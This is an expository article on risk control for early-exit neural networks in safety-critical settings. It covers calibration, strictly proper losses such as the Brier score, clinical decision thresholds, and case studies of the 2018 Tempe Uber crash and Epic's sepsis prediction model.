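# Risk control of predictive distributions for reliable confidence estimates in safety-critical systems

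## Predictive distributions, confidence scores and the decisions that use them

Risk control is a family of statistical methods that adjust a trained machine-learning model so that its expected error on new data stays below a level the user sets. Jazbec, Timans and colleagues (2024), in *Fast yet Safe*, applied it to neural networks that can stop computing early. They wanted to protect both the network's answers and the probabilities behind them, because safety-critical systems depend on the confidence and uncertainty values calculated from those probabilities. Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021), in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, call a system safety-critical if its failure can kill or seriously injure people, severely damage equipment or harm the environment. Their examples are cars and aircraft, but much of medicine also fits the definition.

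### One input, three possible answers

A classifier assigns an input to one of a fixed list of classes. Suppose the input is a photograph of a skin lesion and the classes are mole, keratosis (a harmless growth) and melanoma (a cancer). The classifier computes a probability for each class, and these probabilities, which add up to one, form the predictive distribution. For one photograph, the distribution might be 0.60 for mole, 0.35 for keratosis and 0.05 for melanoma.

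The predicted label is the class with the largest probability, here "mole". A confidence score is one number computed from the distribution, usually that largest probability, 0.60. Some systems instead use the margin, which is the difference between the two largest probabilities, 0.60 − 0.35 = 0.25. Entropy is an uncertainty estimate that uses the probabilities of all the classes. It is the negative sum of each probability times its natural logarithm, here −(0.60 ln 0.60 + 0.35 ln 0.35 + 0.05 ln 0.05) ≈ 0.82. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability. With three classes, its maximum is 1.10, reached when each class has a probability of one third, so the entropy for this photograph is about 75% of the maximum.

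A second photograph might have the last two probabilities swapped, with 0.60 for mole, 0.05 for keratosis and 0.35 for melanoma. The label, confidence score, margin and entropy would be the same, but the probability of cancer would be seven times as high, a difference that matters to a dermatologist.

### Calibration

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a calibrated classifier labels many photographs with a confidence score of 0.80, about 80% of those labels will be correct. The table below shows invented results for 1,000 photographs, grouped by score.

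| Stated probability | Photographs | Correct labels | Observed frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 200 | 110 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 0.80 | 300 | 210 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 0.95 | 500 | 425 | 0.85 | 0.10 |

This classifier is overconfident because every observed frequency is lower than the stated confidence. The average gap, weighted by each group's share of the photographs, is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.09. Researchers call this average the expected calibration error.

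The same classifier gets 74.5% of its labels right, and an engineer could fix its calibration without changing any of them. Accuracy depends only on which class has the largest probability, whereas calibration depends on how large that probability is. Temperature scaling, a common fix, divides the network's raw scores by a constant before converting them into probabilities, which sharpens or flattens the distribution but keeps the classes in the same order.

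Studies from around 2017 onwards mostly found neural networks overconfident, but Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found the reverse in newer ones. On ImageNet, a benchmark of everyday photographs in a thousand classes, the recent network ConvNeXt was more accurate than the older Vision Transformer (86.2% against 81.8%) but worse calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.094 against 0.038. ConvNeXt was underconfident, meaning that it was right more often than its scores implied. Temperature scaling reduced its calibration error to 0.016.

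The cause is unclear. Hekler and colleagues listed network design, the amount and variety of training data, and training methods as possible causes but did not try to separate their effects. The pattern also did not hold on four sets of medical images, where networks built from local image filters, such as ConvNeXt, were more accurate and better calibrated than transformers, regardless of generation. So it seems unwise to guess a network's calibration from its age or accuracy rather than measure it on the kind of data it will be used on.

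Older and simpler statistical models have the same weakness. ADNEX estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, mostly from ultrasound findings, along with the woman's age and a blood marker. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) tested it on 894 women, 434 of whom had cancer. In pairs of one malignant and one benign tumour, ADNEX gave the malignant one the higher probability 91% of the time, which is very good. But its probabilities added up to only about 353 expected cancers, and the actual number was 23% higher.

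The usual calibration error checks only the winning class. In *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks*, Kubaty, Szatkowski and colleagues (2025) prove that a classifier with at least three classes can have a perfectly calibrated largest probability and still have an arbitrarily large log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the truth. Moving probability from a losing class that is sometimes the true one to the other losing classes leaves the largest probability unchanged, but the log loss grows without limit as that class's probability approaches zero. The two skin photographs are a mild case, since swapping keratosis and melanoma leaves the winning class unchanged.

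### Decisions that use the probability

A label would be enough if every mistake cost the same. In medicine that is almost never so, and a doctor who uses a model needs to know at what probability to act. Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, work this out for ADNEX. They measure cost as the percentage of women who die or suffer severe illness:

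- A woman has cancer and her doctors do not intervene: 95.
- She has cancer and they intervene: 15, because treatment fails some patients and harms others.
- Her tumour is benign and they intervene: 5, for surgical complications.
- Her tumour is benign and they leave it alone: 0.

Let p be the probability of cancer. The expected harm is 15p + 5(1 − p) if the doctor intervenes and 95p if she does not. Intervening is better when 80p exceeds 5(1 − p), which happens when p exceeds 5/85, or about 6%. At p = 0.10 the expected harms are 6.0 and 9.5, so she should intervene, while at p = 0.03 they are 5.3 and 2.85, so she should not. In general, the threshold is the harm of a false alarm divided by the sum of that harm and the benefit of a correct intervention. *The threshold model revisited* traces this reasoning to Pauker and Kassirer, who asked at what probability of disease treating and not treating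 have equal expected value.

Wynants and colleagues report that classifying a tumour as malignant when cancer is more likely than not (a 50% threshold) catches 76% of the cancers in their data. The threshold that makes the fewest mistakes overall, 31%, catches 88%, and the 6% threshold, which weighs missed cancers against unnecessary interventions, catches 98%. But at 6%, 39 of every 100 women with benign tumours would have an unnecessary intervention, against 10 at the 50% threshold. Whether the lower threshold is better depends on how serious each kind of error is, and clinicians disagree about this. Van Calster and colleagues report that clinicians from different countries favoured thresholds anywhere from 5% to 40%.

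The calculation also assumes a calibrated model. Suppose that 8% of women like this patient have cancer and the model gives her 5%. The label is "benign" either way and would usually be counted as correct, but she misses an intervention that the calculation supports at 8%. Van Calster and colleagues warn that poor calibration near the threshold can make a model harmful, meaning that doctors would do better to treat everyone, or no one, than to follow it. However, ADNEX understated the risk and still did better than both of those policies at every threshold from 5% to 40%.

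Screening programmes also use a model's output to direct human attention. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes software at 12 German breast-screening sites. The software tags an examination "normal" when the model rates it highly unsuspicious, which happened in 56.7% of cases. When the model rates an examination highly suspicious (1.5% of cases) and the radiologist has passed it as clear, an alert prompts a second look. Examinations rated in between get no tag. Radiologists still read every examination, but the median reading time was 16 seconds for those tagged normal and 30 seconds for those without a tag. Some of that difference must come from the images, since normal ones are easier to read. Even so, an examination that the model wrongly and confidently rates as normal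 typically gets about half as much reading time as an untagged one. Among the women screened with the software's help, 20 whose examinations were tagged normal turned out to have cancer after radiologists referred them for further discussion despite the tag.

A vehicle could use its probabilities in much the same way. For example, a camera network might give an object on the road a probability of 0.90 for "plastic bag" and 0.08 for "child". The most likely label is harmless, but a controller that uses the whole distribution should still slow the car, because hitting a child is far worse than slowing unnecessarily for a bag.

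### Early-exit networks

Cars, phones and household appliances run neural networks on limited hardware, and cars also need results quickly. An ordinary neural network passes every input through all its layers, however easy the input is. For example, a few layers may be enough to recognise a sunflower, but a tiger in snow may need many more (Meronen, Trapp and colleagues, 2023, *Fixing Overconfidence in Dynamic Neural Networks*).

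An early-exit network exploits this difference with small classifiers, called exits, attached to some of its intermediate layers. Each exit computes its own complete predictive distribution. After each exit, the network compares the confidence score with a fixed exit threshold. If the score is high enough, the network outputs that exit's answer and stops. Otherwise it continues to the next exit. If no exit qualifies, the answer comes from the last layer, as in the full model. For example, with a threshold of 0.80 and scores of 0.55 at the first exit and 0.83 at the second, the network stops at the second exit and skips the remaining layers. A lower threshold saves more computation but generally gives worse answers.

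The decision to stop early depends on the confidence scores at the early exits, which are often poor. Kubaty and colleagues measured the calibration error at the exits of three image networks and found averages of 0.16, 0.18 and 0.21 before any correction. Meronen and colleagues found that the second-to-last exit of a standard early-exit network gave wrong answers with high confidence for many images. An inflated score doesn't change an ordinary classifier's answer, but in an early-exit network it stops the computation that might have corrected the answer. *Performance Control in Early Exiting to Deploy Large Models* (2024) describes the result as premature predictions and lower accuracy.

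Calibrating each exit with temperature scaling cut the average errors in the three networks to 0.02, but Kubaty and colleagues argue that calibration is the wrong target for deciding when to stop. A well-calibrated exit correctly gives a low score to an image that no exit can classify, so the network runs to the end, wasting computation, and is still wrong. In one experiment, they sharpened a calibrated network's probabilities until it was overconfident. Its calibration error rose, but it labelled more images correctly for the same amount of computation.

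That experiment scored only the labels. A user who needs just the label should prefer the overconfident network, but it might be a poor choice for a doctor with a 6% threshold.

### Choosing the exit threshold by risk control

An engineer still has to choose the exit threshold, and choosing it by intuition offers no protection against errors. Risk control starts from a loss, a number that measures how bad one output is. The simplest loss is 0 for a correct label and 1 for a wrong one. The risk is the expected loss on new inputs, which can't be computed exactly because those inputs have not arrived yet. Instead, an engineer can run the network on a calibration set, held-out examples not used in training, and record the average loss at each candidate threshold. For an early-exit network, the natural quantity to measure is the extra loss compared with running the full model.

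The user then chooses a tolerable level of risk, for instance 5 extra wrong labels per 100 inputs. The lowest threshold whose average risk on the calibration set meets that level may still give a higher risk on new inputs, because the set may by chance be easier than usual. Risk-control procedures therefore add a safety margin, which shrinks as the set grows. They guarantee that the risk on new inputs stays below the level, either on average over possible calibration sets or for all but a small share of them, provided the new inputs come from the same source as the calibration set. In experiments by Jazbec and colleagues, about 100 calibration examples were enough to be useful.

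The threshold chosen on the calibration set only determines which exit's distribution reaches the user. The name "calibration set" is misleading, because the exits compute the same distributions as before, so no probability becomes better calibrated.

Tuning the threshold to protect the label can still let the probabilities change. For the earlier photograph, the full model gives mole 0.60, melanoma 0.35 and keratosis 0.05. Suppose the network stops at the first exit, which gives mole 0.93, keratosis 0.04 and melanoma 0.03. Both labels are "mole", so a loss that counts wrong labels is the same whether the network stops or continues, whatever the lesion really is. But a doctor who refers patients above a 6% chance of cancer would refer this patient based on the full model's probabilities and send her home based on the first exit's. Jazbec and colleagues therefore use the Brier loss, a squared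 distance that takes the whole distribution into account.

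## Investigations of deployed systems

This section covers two real systems, a self-driving test car in Arizona and a sepsis alarm in US hospitals. The earlier examples of the bag on the road and the lesion were invented. Both cases here concern how software turns uncertain evidence into a single label or alert, though neither involves an early exit.

### The Tempe collision

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo sport utility vehicle under computer control hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car with experimental driving software, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The main source is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the accident report of the National Transportation Safety Board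 (NTSB), an independent US federal agency.

The software detected objects with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", meaning unknown. It then predicted the object's path from its tracking history (the positions at which the sensors had already detected it) and a goal that depended on its label. For example, a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane normally had the goal of continuing along that lane. An "other" object had no goal, and the software assumed it was standing still.

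Whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using its tracking history. The woman's label changed repeatedly in the last six seconds.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between standing still and along the left lane |
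| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and it did not place her in the car's path until 1.5 seconds before impact. It detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but avoiding her then required harder braking than the software allowed. It limited deceleration to 7 m/s² and the rate at which deceleration could increase to 5 m/s³.

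The software delayed braking for one second in every emergency so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. Uber had added this delay to keep false alarms from causing violent manoeuvres. The operator got no warning when the delay began. When it ended, 0.2 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph, the software sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown, because it was designed not to brake hard when that would only make a crash less severe.

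By a rough calculation, the car could have stopped in time if the software had predicted her path correctly 2.6 seconds before impact and braked at once. Within the software's limits, a car travelling at 44.6 mph needs about 42 metres to stop. By the speeds in the Board's timeline, the car was about 50 metres away at 2.6 seconds, when the "bicycle" label first appeared. At 1.5 seconds it was only 28 metres away, which was too close to stop.

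### What a single label discards

The Board's timeline lists labels without probabilities, so any account of the distribution behind them is conjecture, but invented numbers can show what a single label leaves out. Suppose the software gives an object probabilities of 0.41 for vehicle, 0.39 for other, 0.15 for bicycle and 0.05 for pedestrian, and a tenth of a second later the first two swap. The evidence has barely changed, but a program that keeps only the most probable label now predicts a stationary object instead of one moving along a lane. At both moments, it ignores the 20% probability that the object is a cyclist or pedestrian.

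A program that kept all four probabilities could predict a path for each label, weight the paths by probability and slow down even if a pedestrian was unlikely, as in the plastic-bag example. This would help only if one of the predicted paths crossed the road. Uber's software assigned no goal to pedestrians outside a crosswalk, but if the "pedestrian" label persisted, it could predict a crossing from their measured speed.

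Losing the tracking history was a separate fault. Software can avoid it without using probabilities, because an object's past positions don't depend on its label. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep the history when a label changes. It also made crossing mid-block a possible goal for pedestrians and removed the one-second delay. In Uber's simulation of the crash with a later version of the software, the car recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Because that version included several changes, the simulation can't show how much each contributed.

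The Board found that Uber had failed to manage the software's known limitations, including its inability to classify the woman correctly and predict her path. But it named the operator's failure to watch the road, because she was distracted by her phone, as the probable cause. The operator spent 34% of the driving time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, including five of the last six seconds before the crash. The Board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

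It also blamed Uber's inadequate safety culture, in particular its weak risk assessment, poor supervision of operators and failure to counter the complacency that automation encourages. Two other factors were that the woman crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and that the Arizona Department of Transportation did not oversee testing sufficiently.

Uber had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements with that braking active and found that the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real result might have been worse. The result still suggests that a simple backup could have saved her, even if the main software handled uncertainty no better.

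The Tempe report shows in unusual detail how such a system can fail, but a single case report can't establish how common that failure is. Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and labels may have changed repeatedly on many of those trips without causing harm, but trips that end safely don't lead to accident reports.

The report also does not show that risk control would have prevented the death. Risk control limits the average loss over many inputs, and that average can stay below the limit even when the loss is high on a few rare inputs. A woman pushing a bicycle across a dark road may be one of them. A better threshold also would not have restored the discarded tracking history.

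### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and prompt treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a US maker of electronic health records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from vital signs, laboratory results and other entries in the record. The model updates the score every 15 minutes, and each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert (MedCity News, 2021). Because a patient either has sepsis or does not, a single calibrated probability would be the entire predictive distribution.

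*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on past records from Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. The records covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, about 7%.

The area under the curve, or AUC, is the share of pairs that a model ranks correctly, and guessing would give 0.50. ADNEX had an AUC of 0.91, but the sepsis model's was only 0.63. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 for the sepsis model, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

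With alerts at a score of 6 or more, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 (67%) of the sepsis cases. Flagging the same number of stays at random would have caught about 18% of the cases, compared with the model's 33%. Only about 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight patients to find one case. Wong and colleagues also found that the model was poorly calibrated, so a doctor could not safely have used its scores in the kind of calculation that gives ADNEX its 6% threshold.

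Epic objected that the researchers had chosen a low threshold and skipped the tuning that hospitals should do before using the model. In *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Jercich quotes the company as saying that a low threshold suits a rapid-response team willing to check many patients, while attending physicians and nurses would need a higher one. But the threshold of 6 was within Epic's recommended range. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms but missed more than 67% of the cases, and it would not have changed the AUC, which does not depend on the threshold.

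Epic's other argument is stronger. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly, and the company said it would probably have identified them in real use. That is one such patient for every 38 flagged stays. Whether this justifies the extra work depends on the resources each check takes and how much patients benefit from earlier treatment. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model* also mentions a study of 11,500 patients that linked Epic's system to a 4% reduction in deaths from sepsis, though the link alone does not show that the alerts caused the reduction.

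Part of the disagreement was about what counted as sepsis. Epic had trained the model on hospital billing codes and used the time when a clinician intervened as the time of onset. A model trained this way can learn to detect signs that doctors already suspect sepsis, particularly since its inputs included antibiotics. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes later research at Michigan that tested this possibility. When the model used only data collected before patients with sepsis received treatment or medical tests, it did no better than a coin toss. A high score may therefore reflect a doctor's existing suspicion rather than independently confirm it.

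### Beyond one hospital

The 2021 study covered a single academic medical centre, whose result may be unusually good or bad. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* (Malcom) describes research in which the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) found that the original model's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across four US health systems. The 2021 Michigan result falls just below this range and Epic's own figures fall inside it, but the comparison is loose because the newer study defined sepsis differently and also counted emergency patients who were never admitted.

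The study mainly examined the second version of Epic's sepsis model, released in 2022. It combines many decision trees, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients' data, as all four health systems in the study had done. Across 227,091 patient encounters, it outperformed the original at every site. To compare the sites fairly, the researchers found the score at which the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases at each one.

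| Health system | AUC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Patients without sepsis flagged | Flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 12% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 4% | 20% |

Emory's threshold of 37 would catch fewer than 60% of the sepsis cases at Michigan, possibly far fewer. This is an example of distribution shift, made worse because each health system had trained its own version of the model. A hospital could instead use risk control to choose a threshold on its own patients, with a guaranteed limit on the share of cases missed. This wouldn't make the model better at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it. At Michigan, a threshold that misses 40% of cases still flags about one in six patients without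 sepsis.

The results may also somewhat overstate the model's performance. The alerts were already in use, so they could have prompted the tests and antibiotics that the researchers used to identify sepsis, although sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the new model was introduced. The model also needs a blood count to make reliable predictions in the first hour, so the study excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan.

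Performance also depends on whether researchers count patients or predictions. In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the second version, without local retraining, on 31,951 hospital stays. They first used only the highest score from each stay, taken from the eight hours before sepsis began or, for patients without sepsis, from the whole stay. The AUC was 0.86, with six false alerts for every true one. They then checked every hour whether sepsis followed within the next eight, which is closer to what a nurse experiences on a ward. The AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

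Many hospitals silence repeat alerts to avoid overloading staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence after each alert, the AUC fell to 0.53, close to chance. They suggest that early false alarms silenced later alerts, closer to the onset of sepsis. Local training may matter a great deal. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) found that a locally trained version had an AUC of 0.84 for individual predictions over the next eight hours.

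Dutta and colleagues ran that version silently, so its scores could not influence treatment, on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts. They warn that a score of 60, on the model's scale of 0 to 100, does not mean a 60% risk of sepsis. At their best-balanced threshold, a score of 9, the model caught 82% of sepsis cases, and 11% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

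With the scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the calibration error was 0.05. Only 2.9% of the encounters involved sepsis, so the average gap between score and observed frequency was larger than the average risk. A model that gave every patient a 2.9% risk would have had a calibration error of zero, even though it could not distinguish patients with sepsis from those without it.

All these figures use a research definition of sepsis called Sepsis-3. Under the definition that US hospitals use for quality reporting, only 1.2% of the same encounters involved sepsis, and the model's AUC was 0.94 instead of 0.89. Under a third definition, meant for public-health surveillance, the share was 2.0% and the AUC 0.85. A hospital using risk control to set its alert threshold would have to label its calibration set with one of these definitions, and the guarantee would cover only the cases that fit that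 definition.

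## What label-based and distribution-based risks measure

A hospital that sets an alert threshold by risk control must choose both a definition of sepsis and a loss. The loss determines how much each bad prediction adds to the risk, and it can depend on the predicted label alone or on the whole predictive distribution.

### Two losses and one group of patients

The simplest loss, which counts wrong labels, is called the 0-1 loss, and its average is the error rate. The Brier loss uses every probability in the distribution:

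Brier loss = Σₖ (pₖ − yₖ)²

Here pₖ is the probability the model gives to class k, and yₖ is 1 if k is the true class and 0 otherwise. The loss ranges from 0, when the true class has a probability of 1, to 2, when a wrong class has a probability of 1.

Suppose that a group of patients look identical to a model and 70% of them have a certain disease. The full model gives each patient a 0.70 probability of disease, and an early exit gives 0.95. Both label everyone "diseased" and both are wrong 30% of the time, so the gap in 0-1 loss is zero. The Brier losses differ:

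| | Patient has the disease (70%) | Patient does not (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model, 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.42 |
| Early exit, 0.95 | 0.005 | 1.805 | 0.545 |

The early exit does slightly better on the patients who have the disease and much worse on those who don't, and its average is 0.125 higher. A clinic that sends every case with a confidence score below 0.90 to a specialist would send all these patients if it used the full model. If it used the early exit, it would send none of them and would act on a wrong label in 30% of cases.

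Brier scores from different papers are not always on the same scale. For two classes, many authors count only the squared difference for the positive class, which halves the score. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) uses this shorter form, which gives 0.0625 for the gap in the example. Jazbec and colleagues count both classes, so a risk level of 0.05 in their form is equivalent to 0.025 in the shorter one.

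### Strict propriety

Glenn Brier introduced his score in 1950 for probability forecasts of the weather. He wanted a rule that forecasters could not exploit by stating probabilities they did not believe. Statisticians now call such a rule strictly proper, meaning that if the true probabilities are q, stating q gives a lower expected loss than stating anything else.

A short calculation shows that the Brier loss has this property. For class k, yₖ is 1 with probability qₖ, so the average of (pₖ − yₖ)² is the squared distance from pₖ to qₖ plus the variance of yₖ. Adding up the classes gives

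expected Brier loss = Σₖ (pₖ − qₖ)² + Σₖ qₖ(1 − qₖ)

The second sum doesn't depend on the model. In the example it is 0.42, and no model that treats these patients as identical can have a lower average. The first sum is the squared distance between the stated and true probabilities, which is zero only if they match. For the early exit it is 2 × 0.25² = 0.125, which is the gap in the table.

*Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) classifies the 0-1 loss as proper but not strictly proper, because it depends only on which side of 0.5 the probability falls. When the true probability is above 0.5, reporting it gives the lowest expected loss, but so does reporting any other value above 0.5. Controlling only this loss therefore doesn't protect against an exit that replaces 0.70 with 0.95 or 0.51.

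Some plausible losses are worse. If the loss were the absolute difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, its average for these patients would be 0.7(1 − p) + 0.3p = 0.7 − 0.4p. This is lowest at p = 1, so minimizing the loss would favor predictions of complete certainty.

### Calibration, resolution and uncertainty

An average Brier loss combines several qualities of a forecast. The meteorologist Allan Murphy separated them in 1973, and the formula is usually written as

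Brier score = calibration − resolution + uncertainty

The invented classifier from the first section can illustrate the three terms. It labels three groups of skin photographs and gets 74.5% of the labels right overall. In this example, the event is "the label is correct", and the score is the shorter form.

- Calibration is the average squared gap between stated probability and observed frequency: 0.2 × 0.05² + 0.3 × 0.10² + 0.5 × 0.10² = 0.0085. A lower value is better.
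- Resolution is the average squared distance between each group's observed frequency and the overall 74.5%. Here it is 0.2 × (0.55 − 0.745)² + 0.3 × (0.70 − 0.745)² + 0.5 × (0.85 − 0.745)² = 0.0137. A higher value is better because it means that the scores separate reliable labels from unreliable ones.
- Uncertainty is the variance of the event itself, 0.745 × 0.255 = 0.1900.

The Brier score is therefore 0.0085 − 0.0137 + 0.1900 = 0.1848. According to *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013), the uncertainty term equals the score of a forecaster who always states the overall frequency, which makes it a natural benchmark. Here, that forecaster would state 74.5% for every photograph and score 0.1900, only slightly worse than the classifier's 0.1848. Perfect recalibration of the classifier's three scores would lower its Brier score only to 0.1763.

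The hypothetical sepsis model that gives every patient a 2.9% risk is perfectly calibrated, but its resolution is zero, so it only matches the benchmark.

The uncertainty term is irreducible only in the sense that no model can change it. A model with high resolution can offset it, and a perfect forecaster offsets all of it. The unavoidable loss is what remains when a model uses all the information in the input. In 2015, Kull and Flach gave this loss its own term in a four-part decomposition, which *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) describes as complementary to Murphy's three-part decomposition. In the group of identical-looking patients, the uncertainty term and the unavoidable loss both equal 0.42, because the input contains nothing that distinguishes one patient from another.

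*Classifier Calibration* (2021) merges the last two terms, splitting the score into calibration loss and refinement loss, where refinement loss is uncertainty minus resolution. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, extended Murphy's split from two classes to any finite number and to strictly proper scores in general.

An early exit and the full model are scored on the same labels, so subtracting the full model's Brier score from the exit's cancels the uncertainty term. By the formula, the difference is the increase in the calibration term plus the loss of resolution. These can offset each other. If an exit's calibration term and resolution are both 0.010 lower than the full model's, the difference is zero, but the exit is worse at telling patients apart. Detecting this requires computing the two terms separately.

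### The case against other measures

The log loss is also strictly proper, so strict propriety alone doesn't explain the choice of the Brier loss. Jazbec and colleagues compare the Brier loss with several other measures, which they find less practical or less principled. The main candidates differ as follows.

| Measure | What one input's value requires | Largest value | Strictly proper |
|---|---|---|---|
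| 0-1 loss | Predicted and true label | 1 | No |
| Brier loss | Distribution and true label | 2 | Yes |
| Log loss | Probability of the true class | Unlimited | Yes |
| Continuous ranked probability score | Distribution over numbers and the true number | Unlimited, unless the outcome has limits | Yes |
| Expected calibration error | One input has no value | 1 | No |
| Hellinger distance | Two whole distributions | 1, in its usual scaling | No |

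They object to the expected calibration error because it needs bins, groups of inputs with similar confidence scores, and so cannot be calculated for a single input. Results can also depend on the number of bins. When Dimitriadis and colleagues plotted stated probabilities against observed frequencies for rain forecasts in Niamey, Niger, the plot changed drastically between 9, 10 and 11 bins.

But the same paper also gives a method that avoids arbitrary bins. It fits a curve of observed frequency that never falls as the stated probability rises, and the data determine where the curve steps up. Miscalibration is then the average score before recalibration minus the average score after it. Because the curve depends on the whole sample, miscalibration still cannot be measured on one input alone. For example, a single correct label with a confidence of 0.80 is neither well nor badly calibrated.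 The conclusion of Jazbec and colleagues therefore holds, since their form of risk control averages one loss per input, but this dependence on the whole sample is a more basic reason for it than the use of bins.

The log loss does have a value for each input, but Jazbec and colleagues reject it as unbounded and harder to interpret. It is 3.5 if the true class had a probability of 0.03, 9.2 at 0.0001 and infinite at zero. The risk-control guarantees they use require a loss with a maximum, and the safety margin grows with that maximum. An engineer could cap the log loss at 6.9 by treating every probability below 0.001 as 0.001. However, that cap is more than three times the Brier loss's maximum, and the capped loss would ignore differences between probabilities below 0.001.

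The Brier loss is bounded, but it is less sensitive than the log loss to differences between small probabilities. Suppose that 8% of a group of women have cancer, and that one exit predicts 2% and another predicts 15%. The first exit has the lower expected Brier loss because its prediction is closer to 8% (0.0072 above the minimum, against 0.0098). The log loss reverses the order, with 0.053 above the minimum for the first exit and 0.023 for the second. A doctor using the 6% threshold calculated for ovarian tumours would intervene at the true 8% and at the predicted 15%, but would send the women home at 2%. In this case, the exit with the lower log loss is therefore more useful.

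Waghmare and Ziegel point out that different proper scores rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so this reversal is not a flaw specific to either score. The choice of score therefore has to suit the application. For a rare and dangerous class, a capped log loss may be better despite its wider safety margin.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is for numerical outcomes, such as the distance to a pedestrian. Jazbec and colleagues group it with f-divergences, which measure the difference between two distributions and include the Hellinger distance. They object that these measures require the full true distribution and can be too conservative, because using them means trying to control the tail of the distribution.

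The second objection appears to be wrong for the CRPS, which Waghmare and Ziegel define using only the forecast distribution and the one outcome that occurred. The CRPS is the Brier loss (in its shorter form) of the forecast that the outcome will be at most x, integrated over all numbers x. The objection about tails is also doubtful, since Waghmare and Ziegel describe the CRPS as more forgiving than the log loss when a forecast puts its probability near the outcome but not on it.

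A better reason to avoid the CRPS here is that it requires the classes to have an order, and mole, keratosis and melanoma have no natural one. Jazbec and colleagues make a similar point about the ranked probability score, the version of the CRPS for ordered classes, which doesn't treat all distances between classes equally. That would be an advantage for classes such as disease stages, because mistaking stage 1 for stage 4 is worse than mistaking it for stage 2.

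The objection that the true distribution is unknown does apply to the Hellinger distance when it is used to measure closeness to the truth, since we know only the label for a given photograph. It doesn't apply when the distance is used to measure closeness to the full model, which supplies its whole distribution for every input.

### Performance gap risk

Jazbec and colleagues define two risks, both of which compare the early answer with the full model's. The performance gap risk uses true labels:

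performance gap risk = average of (loss of the early answer − loss of the full model's answer)

With the 0-1 loss, the risk is the number of extra wrong labels per input when the model answers early instead of running in full. With the Brier loss, it is the early answer's Brier score minus the full model's. For a single input, this difference ranges from −2 to 2 and is negative when the early answer is better.

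The formula for the expected Brier loss shows what this difference measures. The following step is worked here from the definitions. Let e be the early exit's distribution, f the full model's and q the true probabilities for an input. Both expected losses contain the same second sum, Σₖ qₖ(1 − qₖ), which cancels:

performance gap risk = average of [Σₖ (eₖ − qₖ)² − Σₖ (fₖ − qₖ)²]

The risk is therefore the early exit's squared distance from the truth minus the full model's. Estimating it doesn't require knowing q, because the average difference in loss over labelled examples converges to this risk as the number of examples grows.

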